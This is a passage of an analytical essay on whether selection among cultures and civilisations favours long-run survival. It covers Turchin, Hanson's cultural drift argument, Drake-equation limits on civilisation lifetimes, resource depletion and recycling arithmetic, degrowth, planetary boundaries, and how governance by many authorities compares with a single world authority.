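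F_ST also indicates when a custom can spread even though it costs the people who follow it, such as a duty to fight. Roughly, the benefit to the group must exceed the cost to the individual by a factor of more than

(1 − F_ST)/F_ST

If F_ST is 0.1, the benefit to the group must be more than nine times the loss to the individual, and if it is 0.01, more than 99 times. In 2009 Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath found that neighbouring groups differ about ten times as much in culture as in genes. Selection among groups can therefore act on customs much more easily than on inherited temperament.

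### War and the growth of states

Peter Turchin uses selection among groups to explain how humans came to live in societies of millions. In his view, societies that could get more people to cooperate defeated smaller or less united ones, and the winners' institutions spread. Turchin admits that many evolutionary scientists still doubt that selection among groups is important.

New Guinea looks like a counterexample because no large states arose there, although farming is almost as old as in the Middle East and, by one estimate, 35% of Mae Enga men died in war. Turchin argues that the fighting took place at too small a scale. Clans destroyed one another, but they shared a language and most of their customs, so the outcome had little effect on which culture survived. The island still has more than 1,000 languages. In *Counterproductive Way of War*, he adds that people in mountains can usually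 retreat from an enemy, so even vicious feuds seldom wipe out a whole culture.

The reverse happened on the open grassland of the Eurasian steppe, where speakers of Iranian languages, then of Turkic and Mongolic ones, and finally of Russian spread across thousands of kilometres. Nearly everyone there now speaks a language descended from one of theirs.

Statistical evidence also supports Turchin. In 2020 Thomas Currie, Turchin and colleagues mapped the largest societies in Africa, Europe and Asia over 3,000 years. Large societies were more common where people had farmed for longer and in places closer to the steppe, whose horsemen made war more intense. The land's natural farming potential made no difference. But distance from the steppe is only a proxy for war and could also reflect trade or the spread of horses. Another explanation for New Guinea is its crops. The political scientist James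 Scott has argued that early states depended on grain, which ripens all at once and is easy to tax, whereas New Guineans grew mainly root crops.

Even if Turchin is right, the winners were the societies best at expanding, not necessarily those that lasted longest. The largest premodern empires lasted only about 155 years on average. Van Valen's work on fossils gives a reason to expect this, since rivals that keep improving together may be no safer than before.

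### Hanson's warning

Robin Hanson thinks the modern world has almost stopped selection among cultures. In *Our Big Oops* he compares a culture to a car that leaves the road if the driver corrects too little for its speed and the bends ahead. In his account, cultures stay on course when there are many of them and the failures disappear quickly, and they leave it when their environment changes fast or their customs drift for reasons unrelated to survival.

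In his account, conditions for selection among cultures were good 300 years ago. There were hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease often destroyed those whose customs became maladaptive. The environment changed slowly, since the population doubled only about once in a thousand years. Nations have since absorbed the peasant cultures, and the elites of those nations now share a single culture. The world economy doubles in less than 20 years, and activists win admiration for changing customs. Cultures now rarely die, so selection acts mainly through differences in birth rates, which takes centuries.

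Hanson worries about customs that one person cannot easily change, such as what earns respect or how many children people expect to have. He does not include technology or business, because firms still vary, fail and copy one another, so their methods keep improving.

His main evidence is falling fertility, since healthy species do not normally shrink when they have plenty of food and few enemies. If present trends continue, he expects the world's population and economy to peak and then decline, and invention to stop. Small religious groups with many children, such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), would eventually take over. The Amish and Haredim together number roughly 2.5 million. If they doubled every 20 years, they would match today's world population in a little over 230 years.

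This extrapolation has the same weakness as the one that predicted an infinite population in November 2026. It also assumes that descendants keep their ancestors' customs. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a sympathetic critique, mentions an estimate that about a tenth of Americans descend from the Puritans who came on the *Mayflower*; very few of these descendants live like Puritans.

It is also unclear whether weak selection caused the fall in births. Causes such as contraception and longer schooling explain much of it without any theory of cultural selection. Boyd and Richerson proposed that people copy the successful, who often delay having children to study and build careers. Hanson accepts that copying high-status people lowers births, but argues that stronger selection would have corrected this. Testing his claim would require societies that became rich and educated under strong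 selection, and there are hardly any.

Zhang and Mace start from the observation that cultural diversity is still disappearing quickly. When a small people adopts a national language and way of life, the number of cultures falls, which supports Hanson's claim about lost variety. But these disappearances may be weak evidence of whether the customs worked, because the larger society usually wins through numbers, schools and money.

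### Correcting mistakes, and deciding what counts as one

People can discover that a practice is harmful without their society dying from it. Scientists found that lead in petrol damaged children's brains, and every country eventually stopped selling it for cars. Selection among societies would have taken centuries to end the practice.

Low fertility is harder to correct. Governments know about the problem but have not found a reliable remedy. South Korea spent heavily to encourage births, and its fertility rate still fell below one child per woman. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* considers some ways to restore cultural variety and finds each one blocked. Children leave unusual communities unless those communities are closed to outsiders, and most voters dislike closed communities. Governments that tried to direct culture often did terrible harm. Hanson suggests dividing the world into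 many insular groups, or allowing far more poverty, war and disease, but he admits that either would have severe drawbacks.

Hanson's forecast that invention will stop may also rely too heavily on population size. Boyd told an interviewer that research now relies on specialised institutions and is less sensitive to population, and that he would worry more if the population fell to 100,000. Hanson replies that Boyd overlooks the economic research on population and invention. He accepts that machines as capable as people, if cheap enough, could keep the economy growing, but doubts that they will arrive in time. Recent progress in AI makes that doubt less persuasive.

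A different reply is that an adaptive custom need not be a good one, since "adaptive" in evolution means only that a trait helps its bearers survive or multiply. Raiding neighbours was adaptive on the steppe, for example. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* points out that if the Amish replaced modern liberal culture, selection would be working normally. Hanson's fears about lost liberty and invention come from the values of the culture that would disappear, so he cannot derive them from evolution.

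In an answer that appears to be his, Hanson accepts this and argues that people value parts of their culture that would vanish if another replaced it, just as Romans who loved theirs had a reason to resist the spread of Christianity. He adds that the fall of a worldwide culture would probably be very destructive. In *Our Big Oops* he argues that anyone who wants their descendants to achieve something needs to have descendants. This gives people with particular values a good reason to care about survival, but it does not show that whatever survives is better. A culture might even be right to accept a lower chance of lasting in order to treat people decently.

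### Why one planet cannot rely on selection

Hanson's argument is strongest when applied to dangers that threaten the whole world at once. Selection needs several societies, so that some can fail and others can take their place. A single civilisation covering the planet would have no others to replace it. There would also be no variation between civilisations, so F_ST would be zero and selection could not favour a custom that protects the civilisation, however large the benefit.

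Survival would not make Earth's civilisation safer either. Suppose an observer thinks it is equally likely to be the careful kind or the risky kind in the example above. If it still exists after 10,000 years, the observer can be more than 99.99% sure that it is the careful kind, but its hazard will have stayed the same throughout.

Countries, firms and cities still compete within a worldwide civilisation, and selection among them can improve what they do. It cannot make them careful about a shared catastrophe, because careful and reckless countries would suffer it together. It can even reward recklessness, since a country that builds dangerous weapons faster than its rivals may gain land and influence while everyone shares the added risk of a world war. Such a war could destroy every country, leaving none to learn from the mistake.

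Civilisations on separate planets, by contrast, would face mostly independent disasters, so some astronomers have asked whether selection could work among them.

### Do the growers die out?

The astronomer Michael Papagiannis proposed in *Natural Selection of Stellar Civilizations by the Limits of Growth* (1984) that finite resources would eliminate civilisations that could not stop growing, while those that replaced material growth with other goals would survive. In *The Evolution of Technological Civilizations* (1988), he noted that astronomers estimating how many civilisations exist often assumed lifetimes of one to ten million years. He thought it unrealistic to carry resources between stars, so a civilisation that lasted that long would need practically zero growth in its use of matter and energy.

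The arithmetic supports him. For a civilisation to stay within the Sun's total output for a million years, its energy use would have to grow by less than 0.003% a year on average, doubling no more than once every 23,000 years. Over ten million years, the limit on the growth rate would be a tenth of that.

However, this shows only that growth must end. A civilisation might stop growing because it collapses, or its growth might slow, as human population growth has. Selection would remove growing civilisations only if they could not slow down in time. Without reproduction, selection also requires some non-growing civilisations at the start, like the ten careful ones in the example.

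Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum used a similar idea in 2009 to explain why nobody has found aliens. In their "sustainability solution", rapid growth may be impossible to sustain across a galaxy, so civilisations that expanded quickly would have collapsed and only slower ones would have lasted. The absence of a galactic empire would then be evidence against sustained rapid growth, but not against civilisations that grow slowly or not at all.

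The engineer Colin McInnes had described one such limit in 2002. If a civilisation gathers resources from an expanding sphere and its use of them grows by a fraction g each year, the sphere's volume must grow at the same rate. Its radius, R, then grows at gR/3 a year. That exceeds the speed of light once R passes 3/g light-years, which is 300 light-years at 1% growth. McInnes imagined that a civilisation reaching this "light cage" would either collapse or deliberately limit its growth.

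In 2022, Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett used data on cities to give another reason for growth to fail. Output per person tends to rise by roughly 11% each time a city's population doubles. If the extra output drives further growth, population heads for infinity at a finite date, as in the curve that von Foerster and colleagues fitted in 1960, unless some innovation resets it. Each reset starts from a larger population, so the next crisis comes sooner. With the city figures, doubling the starting population shortens the interval by about 10%. Wong and Bartlett suggest that a civilisation linked into one global city would eventually need innovations faster than it could make them. It would then either burn out or choose stability over growth and become hard to detect.

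This depends on a whole planet behaving like a city. So far the Earth has not. Its population growth slowed half a century ago, while its cities kept growing. That is some evidence that a society can avoid the crisis without either collapsing or deliberately changing its purpose.

### One exception is enough

In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) reject explanations that need every civilisation to behave alike. They call the mistake of applying one culture's behaviour to all of them the "monocultural fallacy". They build on the astrophysicist Michael Hart's 1975 argument that a species could lose interest in space travel in one millennium and regain it in the next, and that even if it never regained interest, other species might feel differently.

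If each of n civilisations independently has a chance p of spreading between the stars, the chance that none does is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, there is a 90% chance that none of ten civilisations spreads, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance that none of a thousand does. For there to be at least an even chance that none of a thousand spreads, p would have to be no more than about 0.07%.

One expanding civilisation could also fill the Galaxy quickly compared with its age of about ten billion years. Wright and colleagues imagine one whose ships travel at a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, roughly as fast as existing space probes. Each settlement sends out a ship every 10,000 years, no ship can go further than about 33 light-years, and the technology never improves. A trip to the nearest stars takes about 100,000 years, and in that time those stars move and others come within range. Settled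 systems also drift apart, so settlers don't get stuck behind regions that are already settled. The whole Galaxy would be full within 100 million to a billion years.

Wright and colleagues object that supporters of the sustainability solution would have to explain why fast growth always ends in collapse rather than in slower growth, and why a collapse in one place prevents settlement everywhere else. They add that civilisations around different stars could not share an economy when messages take years to arrive, so one could fail without bringing down the others. Similarly, early humans spread out of Africa in separate bands, and humanity could keep spreading even if many of those bands died out.

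Settlement does not need a growing population either. European colonists crossed the Atlantic in small numbers and for many reasons, mostly once ships made the voyage possible. Settlements whose populations never grew would still fill the Galaxy if each sent out a ship every 10,000 years. Long-lived, stable civilisations might spread better than hasty ones because they would have more time to launch ships.

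This objection is strong against a universal rule that civilisations stay at home, but the slow-ship scenario needs careful settlers. As Wright and colleagues acknowledge, settlements must last longer, on average, than the time between successful launches. The risky civilisations in the earlier example last only 1,000 years on average. If they launched one ship every 10,000 years, each would found an average of 0.1 daughter settlements, and its line would soon die out.

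Risky settlers would need ships much faster than today's to found 22,000 descendant settlements in 10,000 years. About that many stars lie within 110 light-years of the Sun, so their frontier would have to advance at about 1% of the speed of light, a hundred times as fast as today's probes. Each new settlement would also have to become self-sufficient and ready to found others within a few centuries. Nobody has yet built a settlement beyond the Earth that could survive without supplies. If no species can build one, Hart's argument fails, because a physical obstacle, unlike a lack of interest, would apply to everyone.

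Where civilisations can settle other planets, selection would favour whatever makes them spread, the reverse of the selection Papagiannis described. Civilisations that stay at home may last for millions of years, but those that each found several daughter civilisations will soon outnumber them. Caution would help only as far as it keeps settlements alive long enough to found others.

### What the silence implies

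Astronomers have found no sign of any other civilisation. Radio searches are weak evidence that none exists, because they have covered only certain frequencies, signal strengths and directions for short periods. The absence of settlers in the solar system is stronger evidence against civilisations that fill galaxies, but other civilisations could still exist if they are rare, short-lived, quiet or unable to travel.

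Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, try to turn the silence into a limit on lifetimes. They use a short form of the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake devised to estimate the number of civilisations in the Galaxy:

N = N_p × f × L/T

N is the number of technological civilisations that exist at one time, N_p is the number of Earth-like habitable planets, and f is the share of these planets that ever produce such a civilisation. L is how long a civilisation lasts, and T is how long its planet can support life. They assume that N_p is one million, T is five billion years and f is 1, so every habitable planet produces a technological civilisation exactly once. If no more than one exists at a time, and that one is ours, L can be at most 5,000 years.

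The limit depends heavily on the assumptions. Rahvar and Rouhani cite an estimate of 250,000 habitable planets but consider anything from 100,000 to ten million plausible. The share of these planets that produce civilisations is far less certain.

| Habitable planets | Share that produce a technological civilisation | Longest lifetime with one civilisation at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | All | 500 years |
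| 1 million | All | 5,000 years |
| 250,000 | All | 20,000 years |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 | 500,000 years |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 50 million years |

Rahvar and Rouhani defend f = 1 by arguing that life began soon after the Earth cooled and that evolution tends towards complexity. But on Earth only one species out of perhaps a billion has built a technological society, and that took about four billion years. Rahvar and Rouhani stress that their figure is an upper limit under optimistic assumptions, and that civilisations could last much less time.

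Even on those assumptions, silence is compatible with lifetimes longer than 5,000 years. If civilisations lasted 50,000 years, about ten would exist at once, typically some 9,500 light-years apart by the paper's method. A ship at a tenth of the speed of light would take 95,000 years to cross that distance, longer than the civilisation that built it would last. Rahvar and Rouhani accept that lifetimes between 5,000 and 100,000 years fit the silence. Only much longer lifetimes are hard to reconcile with it.

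They are less convincing about radio. They say that astronomers can see the Galaxy's whole history over the past 100,000 years or so, because light takes up to that long to cross it. But astronomers see each star at a single moment, which is further in the past the further away the star is. If a civilisation 20,000 light-years away broadcast only between 15,000 and 10,000 years ago, its first signals will not reach us for another 5,000 years.

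L is also an average, and a few long-lived civilisations can account for most of it. If 99% of civilisations last 1,000 years and 1% last a million, the average is about 11,000 years, and about nine in ten of those existing at any moment are the long-lived kind. For the average to be at most 5,000 years, no more than about four in 1,000 could be long-lived. We can therefore infer little from a limit on the average about how long a typical civilisation lasts, or whether ours has a good chance of being an exception.

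Searches of other galaxies test the expansion argument more directly. A civilisation that captured much of a galaxy's starlight would have to release it as waste heat, which infrared telescopes could detect. In 2015 Wright's team, led by Roger Griffith, reported on about 100,000 galaxies and found none that turned more than 85% of its starlight into waste heat. This is good evidence that civilisations almost never use nearly all of a galaxy's energy, but much weaker evidence against settlement, because a civilisation could live around every star and use only a tiny share of the light.

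## What long-run survival would require of governance and resource use

Astronomers could easily miss a civilisation that had lasted by using few resources, so ideas about what long-run survival requires have to come from arithmetic and from experience on Earth. A survival criterion is a condition a civilisation must meet to have any chance of lasting indefinitely. One is that its yearly risk of ending must fall fast enough for the sum of those risks over all future years to be finite. Others concern what it consumes and who has the power to restrain it.

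### Making a finite stock last

A finite stock lasts for ever only if total future use never exceeds it. A stock worth 100 years of present use runs out in 55 years if use grows by 2% a year. If use instead falls by 1% a year, total future use is 1/0.01, or 100 times this year's use, so the stock never runs out. In general, a stock worth n years of present use lasts for ever if use falls by at least 1/n each year. If people keep use constant for 50 years before they start cutting, only 50 years' worth is left, and they must then cut by 2% a year.

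If people cut their use of newly mined material by 1% a year, they would use 37% as much as now after a century and 0.7% after five centuries. A society can therefore meet the condition only if it can eventually live almost without such material. It could switch to renewable sources such as sunlight, or reuse what it has already mined.

If people recover a share ρ of a material after each use, each tonne mined provides 1 + ρ + ρ² + … = 1/(1 − ρ) tonnes of use in total. The table applies this formula to the same 100-year stock.

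| Share recovered each time | Total use from each tonne | Lifetime at constant use | Lifetime if use grows 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 tonne | 100 years | 55 years |
| 24% | 1.3 tonnes | 132 years | 64 years |
| 95% | 20 tonnes | 2,000 years | 186 years |
| 99% | 100 tonnes | 10,000 years | 265 years |

Recycling helps a society far more when its use of materials is steady than when it is growing. At 95% recovery, use would have to fall by only 0.05% a year for the stock to last for ever. Growth cancels most of this benefit, and the table overstates what remains because it assumes that materials can be reused immediately. If products last 30 years and use grows by 2% a year, today's scrap comes from products made when use was 55% of its current level, so even perfect recycling would meet only about half of today's demand. Gazeau (2026) writes in *Earth as a Closed Life-Support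 System* that recycling delays thresholds without removing them.

### The case for degrowth

Recycling supplies about 24% of the metals and 12% of all materials used in the European Union, according to *The Physics of Sustainability* (Halloy, Chatzimpiros and colleagues, 2025). These figures understate how much of the scrap they receive recyclers recover, since much of the metal in use is still inside buildings and machines, but they show how much a growing economy still depends on mines.

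Halloy and colleagues think energy is a problem mainly because of power density, the power a source delivers per square metre. Coal and ore are concentrated stocks that people can use up as fast as they like, while sunlight and wind are thinly spread flows. A fossil-fuel power station can deliver a billion watts, which takes 10 to 100 km² of solar panels to match. A poor-quality coal mine yields about a thousand times as much fuel per square metre as a forest used for charcoal.

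Industry also dilutes its materials. Miners must process 100 kg of rock to get 1 kg of copper from a 1% ore, and manufacturers then mix the copper into products from which it is hard to recover. Some steel alloys contain up to 20 elements, many in trace amounts. Halloy and colleagues use the term "zombie technologies" for those that depend on stocks of mined metal, including solar panels and electric cars, because they keep spreading although they cannot last.

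Their remedy is degrowth, a deliberate reduction in the use of materials and power until society reaches a steady state that sunlight can sustain. They would combine it with technologies that run on renewable flows at low power density and use abundant or recyclable materials. Food is a particular difficulty. They cite an estimate that, with today's land use and diets, farms could feed about 13 billion people with industrial fertiliser but between 4 and 12 billion with organic fertiliser. Today's population is 8.3 billion.

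The argument from power density seems to me weaker than the one from materials. At 10 watts per square metre, solar panels supplying all the energy the world now uses would cover about 2 million km², or 1.3% of the land. Halloy and colleagues also claim that replacing the world's coal with charcoal would take a third of all land, but their own rounded figures give about 7%, and hardly anyone proposes to run industry on charcoal. Panels consist mostly of glass, aluminium and silicon, which are abundant, and they typically generate as much energy as was used to make them within about three years.

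Halloy and colleagues are also unclear about how far resource use must fall. In 2025 they called for reductions comparable to the growth of the industrial era, which would mean cutting use by 90% or more. Their follow-up, *Designing sustainability under Earth-system rate constraints* (2026), describes the limits of a sustainable economy as uncertain and largely unexplored. It accepts that used materials can be purified, but argues that purification can't keep pace with today's rate of use.

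The follow-up's most practical point is that lifetimes matter as much as materials. If buildings last 50 years, a country must replace 2% of them each year to keep the same number. If they last 100 years, replacing them takes half as much cement and steel each year, and nobody has to live in a smaller home.

### Does growth pay for safety?

The usual reply is that growth pays for safety and better technology. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people are willing to give up consumption for safety only once they are rich. Growing markets also made solar panels cheap, and a poorer world might never have developed them. According to *Ecological limits*, sceptics also expect technology to enlarge the resource stock, but in World3 doubling the stock only led to a collapse from pollution.

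The two sides are partly talking about different quantities. Halloy and colleagues define degrowth in kilograms and watts, while economists measure growth by the value of what people produce. A society could in principle use less material and energy while producing more value. If output grew by 2% a year while material use fell by 1%, each tonne would have to support about 3% more output every year, or about 20 times as much after a century. The energy used per unit of world output has recently fallen by only 1–2% a year.

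Halloy and colleagues say the economy cannot grow while every kind of environmental impact falls, because that would violate the laws of thermodynamics. Those laws set a minimum for the energy needed to smelt a tonne of iron, but they do not limit what people will pay for music or medical advice. Material use cannot fall to zero, though, because everyone needs food and shelter. Growth in energy and material use on Earth must end within a few centuries, if only because of waste heat. Whether that growth should end now depends on whether the extra wealth goes into safety and cleaner technology, which growth does not guarantee.

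### Bounds, and the policies that respect them

A society can also run out of places to put its waste. Gazeau argues that whichever reserve runs out first sets the limit, just as a lack of oxygen kills a person sooner than a lack of food. In his numerical example, natural processes can clear the waste from at most 10 units of economic activity. If waste slows growth as soon as it builds up, activity settles at about 6 units. If the effect is delayed, activity can stay above 10 while waste keeps accumulating.

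The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed viability theory, which can be used to work out when it is too late to avoid such a limit. Given the bounds that people want to respect, the viability kernel is the set of all states from which at least one policy would keep the system within those bounds for ever. A system outside the kernel may still be within the bounds, but no policy can keep it there for ever.

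*Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) applies this to a lake that receives fertiliser from farms. As a simplified, invented example, suppose that the lake stays clear while it holds no more than 100 tonnes of phosphorus, and that it loses a tenth of its phosphorus every year. Farmers can reduce the amount they add by at most 1 tonne a year. The lake now holds 80 tonnes. If the farmers add 15 tonnes this year and then cut as fast as they can, the lake peaks just below 100 tonnes. If they add 16, it passes 100 in the fourth year whatever they do, even though it looks just as healthy today.

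Waiting has the same effect. If the farmers add 14 tonnes this year and cut from next year, the lake is safe. If they add 14 tonnes for three years before cutting, the lake passes the limit in the fifth year, although it held only 96 tonnes when they began to cut.

Mathias, Anderies and Janssen (2017), in *On our rapidly shrinking capacity to comply with the planetary boundaries*, used a standard economic model to calculate how delaying climate policy raises the lowest achievable peak in atmospheric carbon dioxide. They set an upper bound of 550 parts per million (ppm) up to 2100. In the model, effective policies starting in 2010 could keep the peak to 440 ppm. Starting in 2025 raised it to 495 ppm, and starting in 2035 raised it to 538 ppm. All policies starting later crossed the bound. Even with policies from 2010, returning to 350 ppm by 2100 required removing carbon dioxide from the air.

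Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management*, found a harder choice in a simpler model. Carbon dioxide had to stay below 450 ppm and, to limit poverty, world output had to stay above its level in 2000. In the model, people could halve the economy's basic growth rate, make renewable energy cheaper relative to fossil fuels, or do both. From roughly the state of the world in 2015, no combination of these measures led to lasting clean energy without first crossing the carbon limit. Holding growth down permanently could keep carbon dioxide below the limit, but climate damage would then cancel the remaining growth, and the economy would stagnate on fossil fuels.

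This result illustrates the degrowth dispute, because reaching lasting safety means going through a period of greater danger. It depends on a very rough guess that renewables would need about eight times as much accumulated experience to compete with fossil fuels on price. Solar and wind power have since become the cheapest new sources of electricity in most of the world, so the real choice is probably less stark.

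### Planetary boundaries

The best-known attempt to set such bounds for the whole Earth is the planetary boundaries framework, which Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed in 2009. It covers nine processes that keep the planet roughly as it has been for the last 11,000 years, during which farming and cities developed. Planetary Health Check (2026), a yearly assessment from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, finds that people have pushed seven of them beyond the safe range. The table combines this assessment with the risk levels that Sangomla (2026) reports in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*.

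| Process | Main human pressure | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | Greenhouse gases | High risk |
| Biosphere | Loss of species and wild habitats | High risk |
| Nutrient flows | Nitrogen and phosphorus from fertiliser | High risk |
| Novel substances | Plastics and synthetic chemicals | High risk |
| Land use | Clearing of forests | Increasing risk |
| Fresh water | Changes to rivers and soil moisture | Increasing risk |
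| Ocean acidity | Carbon dioxide dissolving in the sea | Increasing risk |
| Ozone layer | Chlorine and bromine compounds | Safe |
| Airborne particles | Smoke and industrial pollution | Safe on average, but not in every region |

Seven of the nine planetary boundaries have been breached, all seven breaches are at their highest recorded levels, and only ozone and airborne particles have improved over the past decade, according to We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026). DW reports three breaches in 2009, four in 2015 and six in 2023. This rise partly reflects better measurement, because in 2009 scientists had not yet set limits for some processes, including novel substances.

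*Managing and mitigating future public health risks* treats the boundaries as markers of risk to human survival and explains that each sits at the cautious end of a zone of uncertainty, before the point where change might become irreversible. Crossing one is therefore a warning and does not show that the world has left its viability kernel. Leaving the conditions of the last 11,000 years would make farming harder for billions of people, but it would not necessarily end a technological civilisation.

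### Many authorities or one

A policy that would keep the world within bounds works only if somebody can carry it out. Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist, studied communities that had limited their use of shared resources for centuries without a strong central government. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes the Swiss village of Törbel, which has had written rules for its shared land since 1483. A 1517 rule let each household graze only as many cows as it could feed through the winter. Farmers around Valencia in Spain have run shared irrigation canals for nearly 600 years, and their water court still meets every week.

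Ostrom found that lasting arrangements for sharing a resource set clear limits on who could use it and let users help make the rules. Monitors answered to the users, and penalties began small and rose for repeat offenders. Larger schemes worked in layers, with local groups inside regional ones. She called a system of many overlapping authorities polycentric, and later argued that countries, cities and firms should act on climate change without waiting for a single global treaty.

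These cases show that people can share a resource for centuries without a ruler or private ownership. They are weaker evidence of how often this works, because Ostrom chose many of them because they had lasted a long time, though she also studied failures. The groups had between about 50 and 15,000 members, who could see what their neighbours were doing. The resources renewed themselves, and one village's failure did not endanger the rest of the world.

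Bostrom's answer to the most dangerous technologies is nearly the opposite: near-total surveillance and effective global governance. He uses the term "singleton" for a world with one highest decision-maker, which might be a democracy or a dictatorship.

Whether one authority is safer than many depends on how many would have to fail to cause a disaster. Suppose there are ten independent authorities, each with a 10% chance of making a terrible mistake. If one mistake is enough to cause a catastrophe, such as the release of an engineered virus, the chance of catastrophe is 65%. If the catastrophe happens only when all ten fail, such as every country losing its seeds and skills, the chance is one in ten billion. With a single authority, the chance is 10% in both cases, so it is safer than ten when any one reckless actor can cause the disaster, but more dangerous when one survivor is enough to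 avoid it.

Overlapping authorities are much better than a single world authority at correcting mistakes. A region can copy a neighbour whose fishing rules work, but a world authority has no neighbours to learn from. It could try different rules in different places, but it would have to choose to do so, and to admit failure when the results showed it was wrong. Hanson's warning about a single world culture applies fully to a world authority.

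A single world authority is also a greater danger to freedom than overlapping authorities are. Past tyrannies often ended through foreign defeat or competition, and a world state would face neither. In 2008 the economist Bryan Caplan guessed a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. A world government might also stop development to preserve stability, as von Hoerner feared. Bostrom's argument is strong if a black ball is coming, but a permanent tyranny might be nearly as bad as the disaster it prevents. Overlapping authorities can be oppressive too, as when a village treats its minorities badly, but people can at least move away.

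The two approaches are partly compatible. Ostrom's layers allow a higher authority for problems that lower ones can't solve, and that authority need not govern everything. The best example is the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every country eventually joined, the treaty restricted trade with those that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries to comply. The ozone layer is now recovering. But these chemicals were far easier to give up than fossil fuels, because a few companies made most of them and soon had substitutes.

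### Citizens' assemblies

Luke Kemp thinks the main danger, at any scale, is who makes the decisions. In *Goliath's Curse* he argues for citizens' assemblies, chosen by lottery from the whole population, as juries are. Members hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Because they have no election to win or fortune to protect, they should be less likely than politicians or company directors to accept a risk to everyone for private gain. The proposal follows from his view that elites who extract too much bring societies down.

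Citizens' assemblies have been effective on some difficult questions. In Ireland, 99 citizens recommended allowing abortion, and voters agreed by 66% to 34% in a 2018 referendum. In France, the government weakened many of the climate proposals that 150 citizens drew up in 2019 and 2020. An assembly that can only advise still depends on the elites it was meant to replace.

There is hardly any evidence that government by lottery makes a state last longer. Classical Athens chose its governing council by lot, and its democracy lasted about 190 years with two short breaks, close to the average for premodern states. Athenians could correct themselves quickly, as in 427 BC, when they voted to kill all the men of the rebellious city of Mytilene and reversed the decision the next day. But twelve years later they voted to invade Sicily, where they lost their fleet. Assemblies chosen by lot would do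 little about rivalry between states, since citizens who fear a foreign enemy may want more weapons too.

### Settlement beyond Earth

People could create several civilisations instead of making one safer. The Space Review's *The civilization survival scale* ranks civilisations by what it would take to destroy them. A Level 1 civilisation can live in every habitat on its planet, a Level 2 civilisation throughout its planetary system, and a Level 3 civilisation around several stars. The argument comes from biology, where species that live in many habitats, such as coyotes, are less likely to die out.

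Having several settlements could greatly improve a civilisation's chance of survival. If two settlements each have a one-in-six chance of ending in a given century, and their disasters are independent, the chance that both end in that century is 1 in 36. With three, it is 1 in 216. A civilisation that began with one settlement, added another every century and replaced any it lost would have about an 81% chance of lasting forever, even if no settlement ever became safer. Adding settlements is therefore a second way to make total risk finite.

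Settling several worlds protects a civilisation only against independent disasters. Any fixed chance, however small, of a disaster that destroyed every settlement at once would still be fatal eventually. An asteroid impact or volcanic eruption on Earth would not affect Mars, but a war between planets might, and a fatal flaw in a technology that all of them used would.

The settlements must also be able to live without Earth, and no habitat built so far comes close. In the early 1990s eight people lived for two years inside Biosphere 2, a sealed complex in Arizona with its own farm and forest. Soil microbes used up so much oxygen that the managers had to pump more in. The International Space Station now recovers about 98% of its water, but its food comes from Earth. A self-sufficient refuge in Antarctica or under the sea would protect against most disasters about as well and much more cheaply,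 since even a badly damaged Earth has air and water. Humanity has no lasting communities in either place, so it has not reached Level 1 on the Space Review's scale.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expanding into space would create new dangers. Like Ord, he worries that people could turn asteroid deflection into a weapon. He also expects settlers on different worlds to grow apart in culture and perhaps in biology, and warns that they could become enemies. He therefore wants humanity to put off large-scale settlement and use space mainly to protect the Earth.

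The wars Deudney describes are speculative, and so are the colonies that would fight them, but he is right that distance would weaken control. A world authority that watched everyone on Earth for dangerous experiments could not easily do the same on Mars. That would be a serious loss if one group's virus or weapon could reach every planet, but a great advantage if the authority had become a tyranny.

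### Where the world stands in 2026

Fossil fuels are likely to cause too much warming before they run out. Known coal reserves would last for more than a century at present use. But the Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists, estimated that from the start of 2026, about 25 more years of emissions at the present level would leave only an even chance of keeping warming below 2 °C. By the rule for finite stocks, emissions would have to fall by about 4% a year. After ten more years at the present level, they would have to fall by nearly 7% a year. Emissions from fossil fuels rose by about 1% in 2025.

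The atmosphere now contains 426 ppm of carbon dioxide, according to Globaia (2026). At the recent rise of about 2.5 ppm a year, the concentration would pass 550 ppm, the bound used by Mathias and colleagues, in the 2070s. Their results suggest that only policies that take full effect by about 2035 can keep it below that bound. Fossil fuels still supply about 80% of the world's energy. Renewable sources generate about a third of the world's electricity, but electricity makes up only about a fifth of final energy use.

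The Paris Agreement on climate change is closer to Ostrom's approach than to Bostrom's, because countries set their own targets and nobody can enforce them. The United States, the second-largest emitter, left the agreement in January 2026. Other countries, states and cities can still help by cutting their own emissions.

Overlapping authorities are less suited to controlling nuclear weapons, because one government's mistake could cause a catastrophe. Nine states have these weapons, and no treaty now limits the two largest arsenals.
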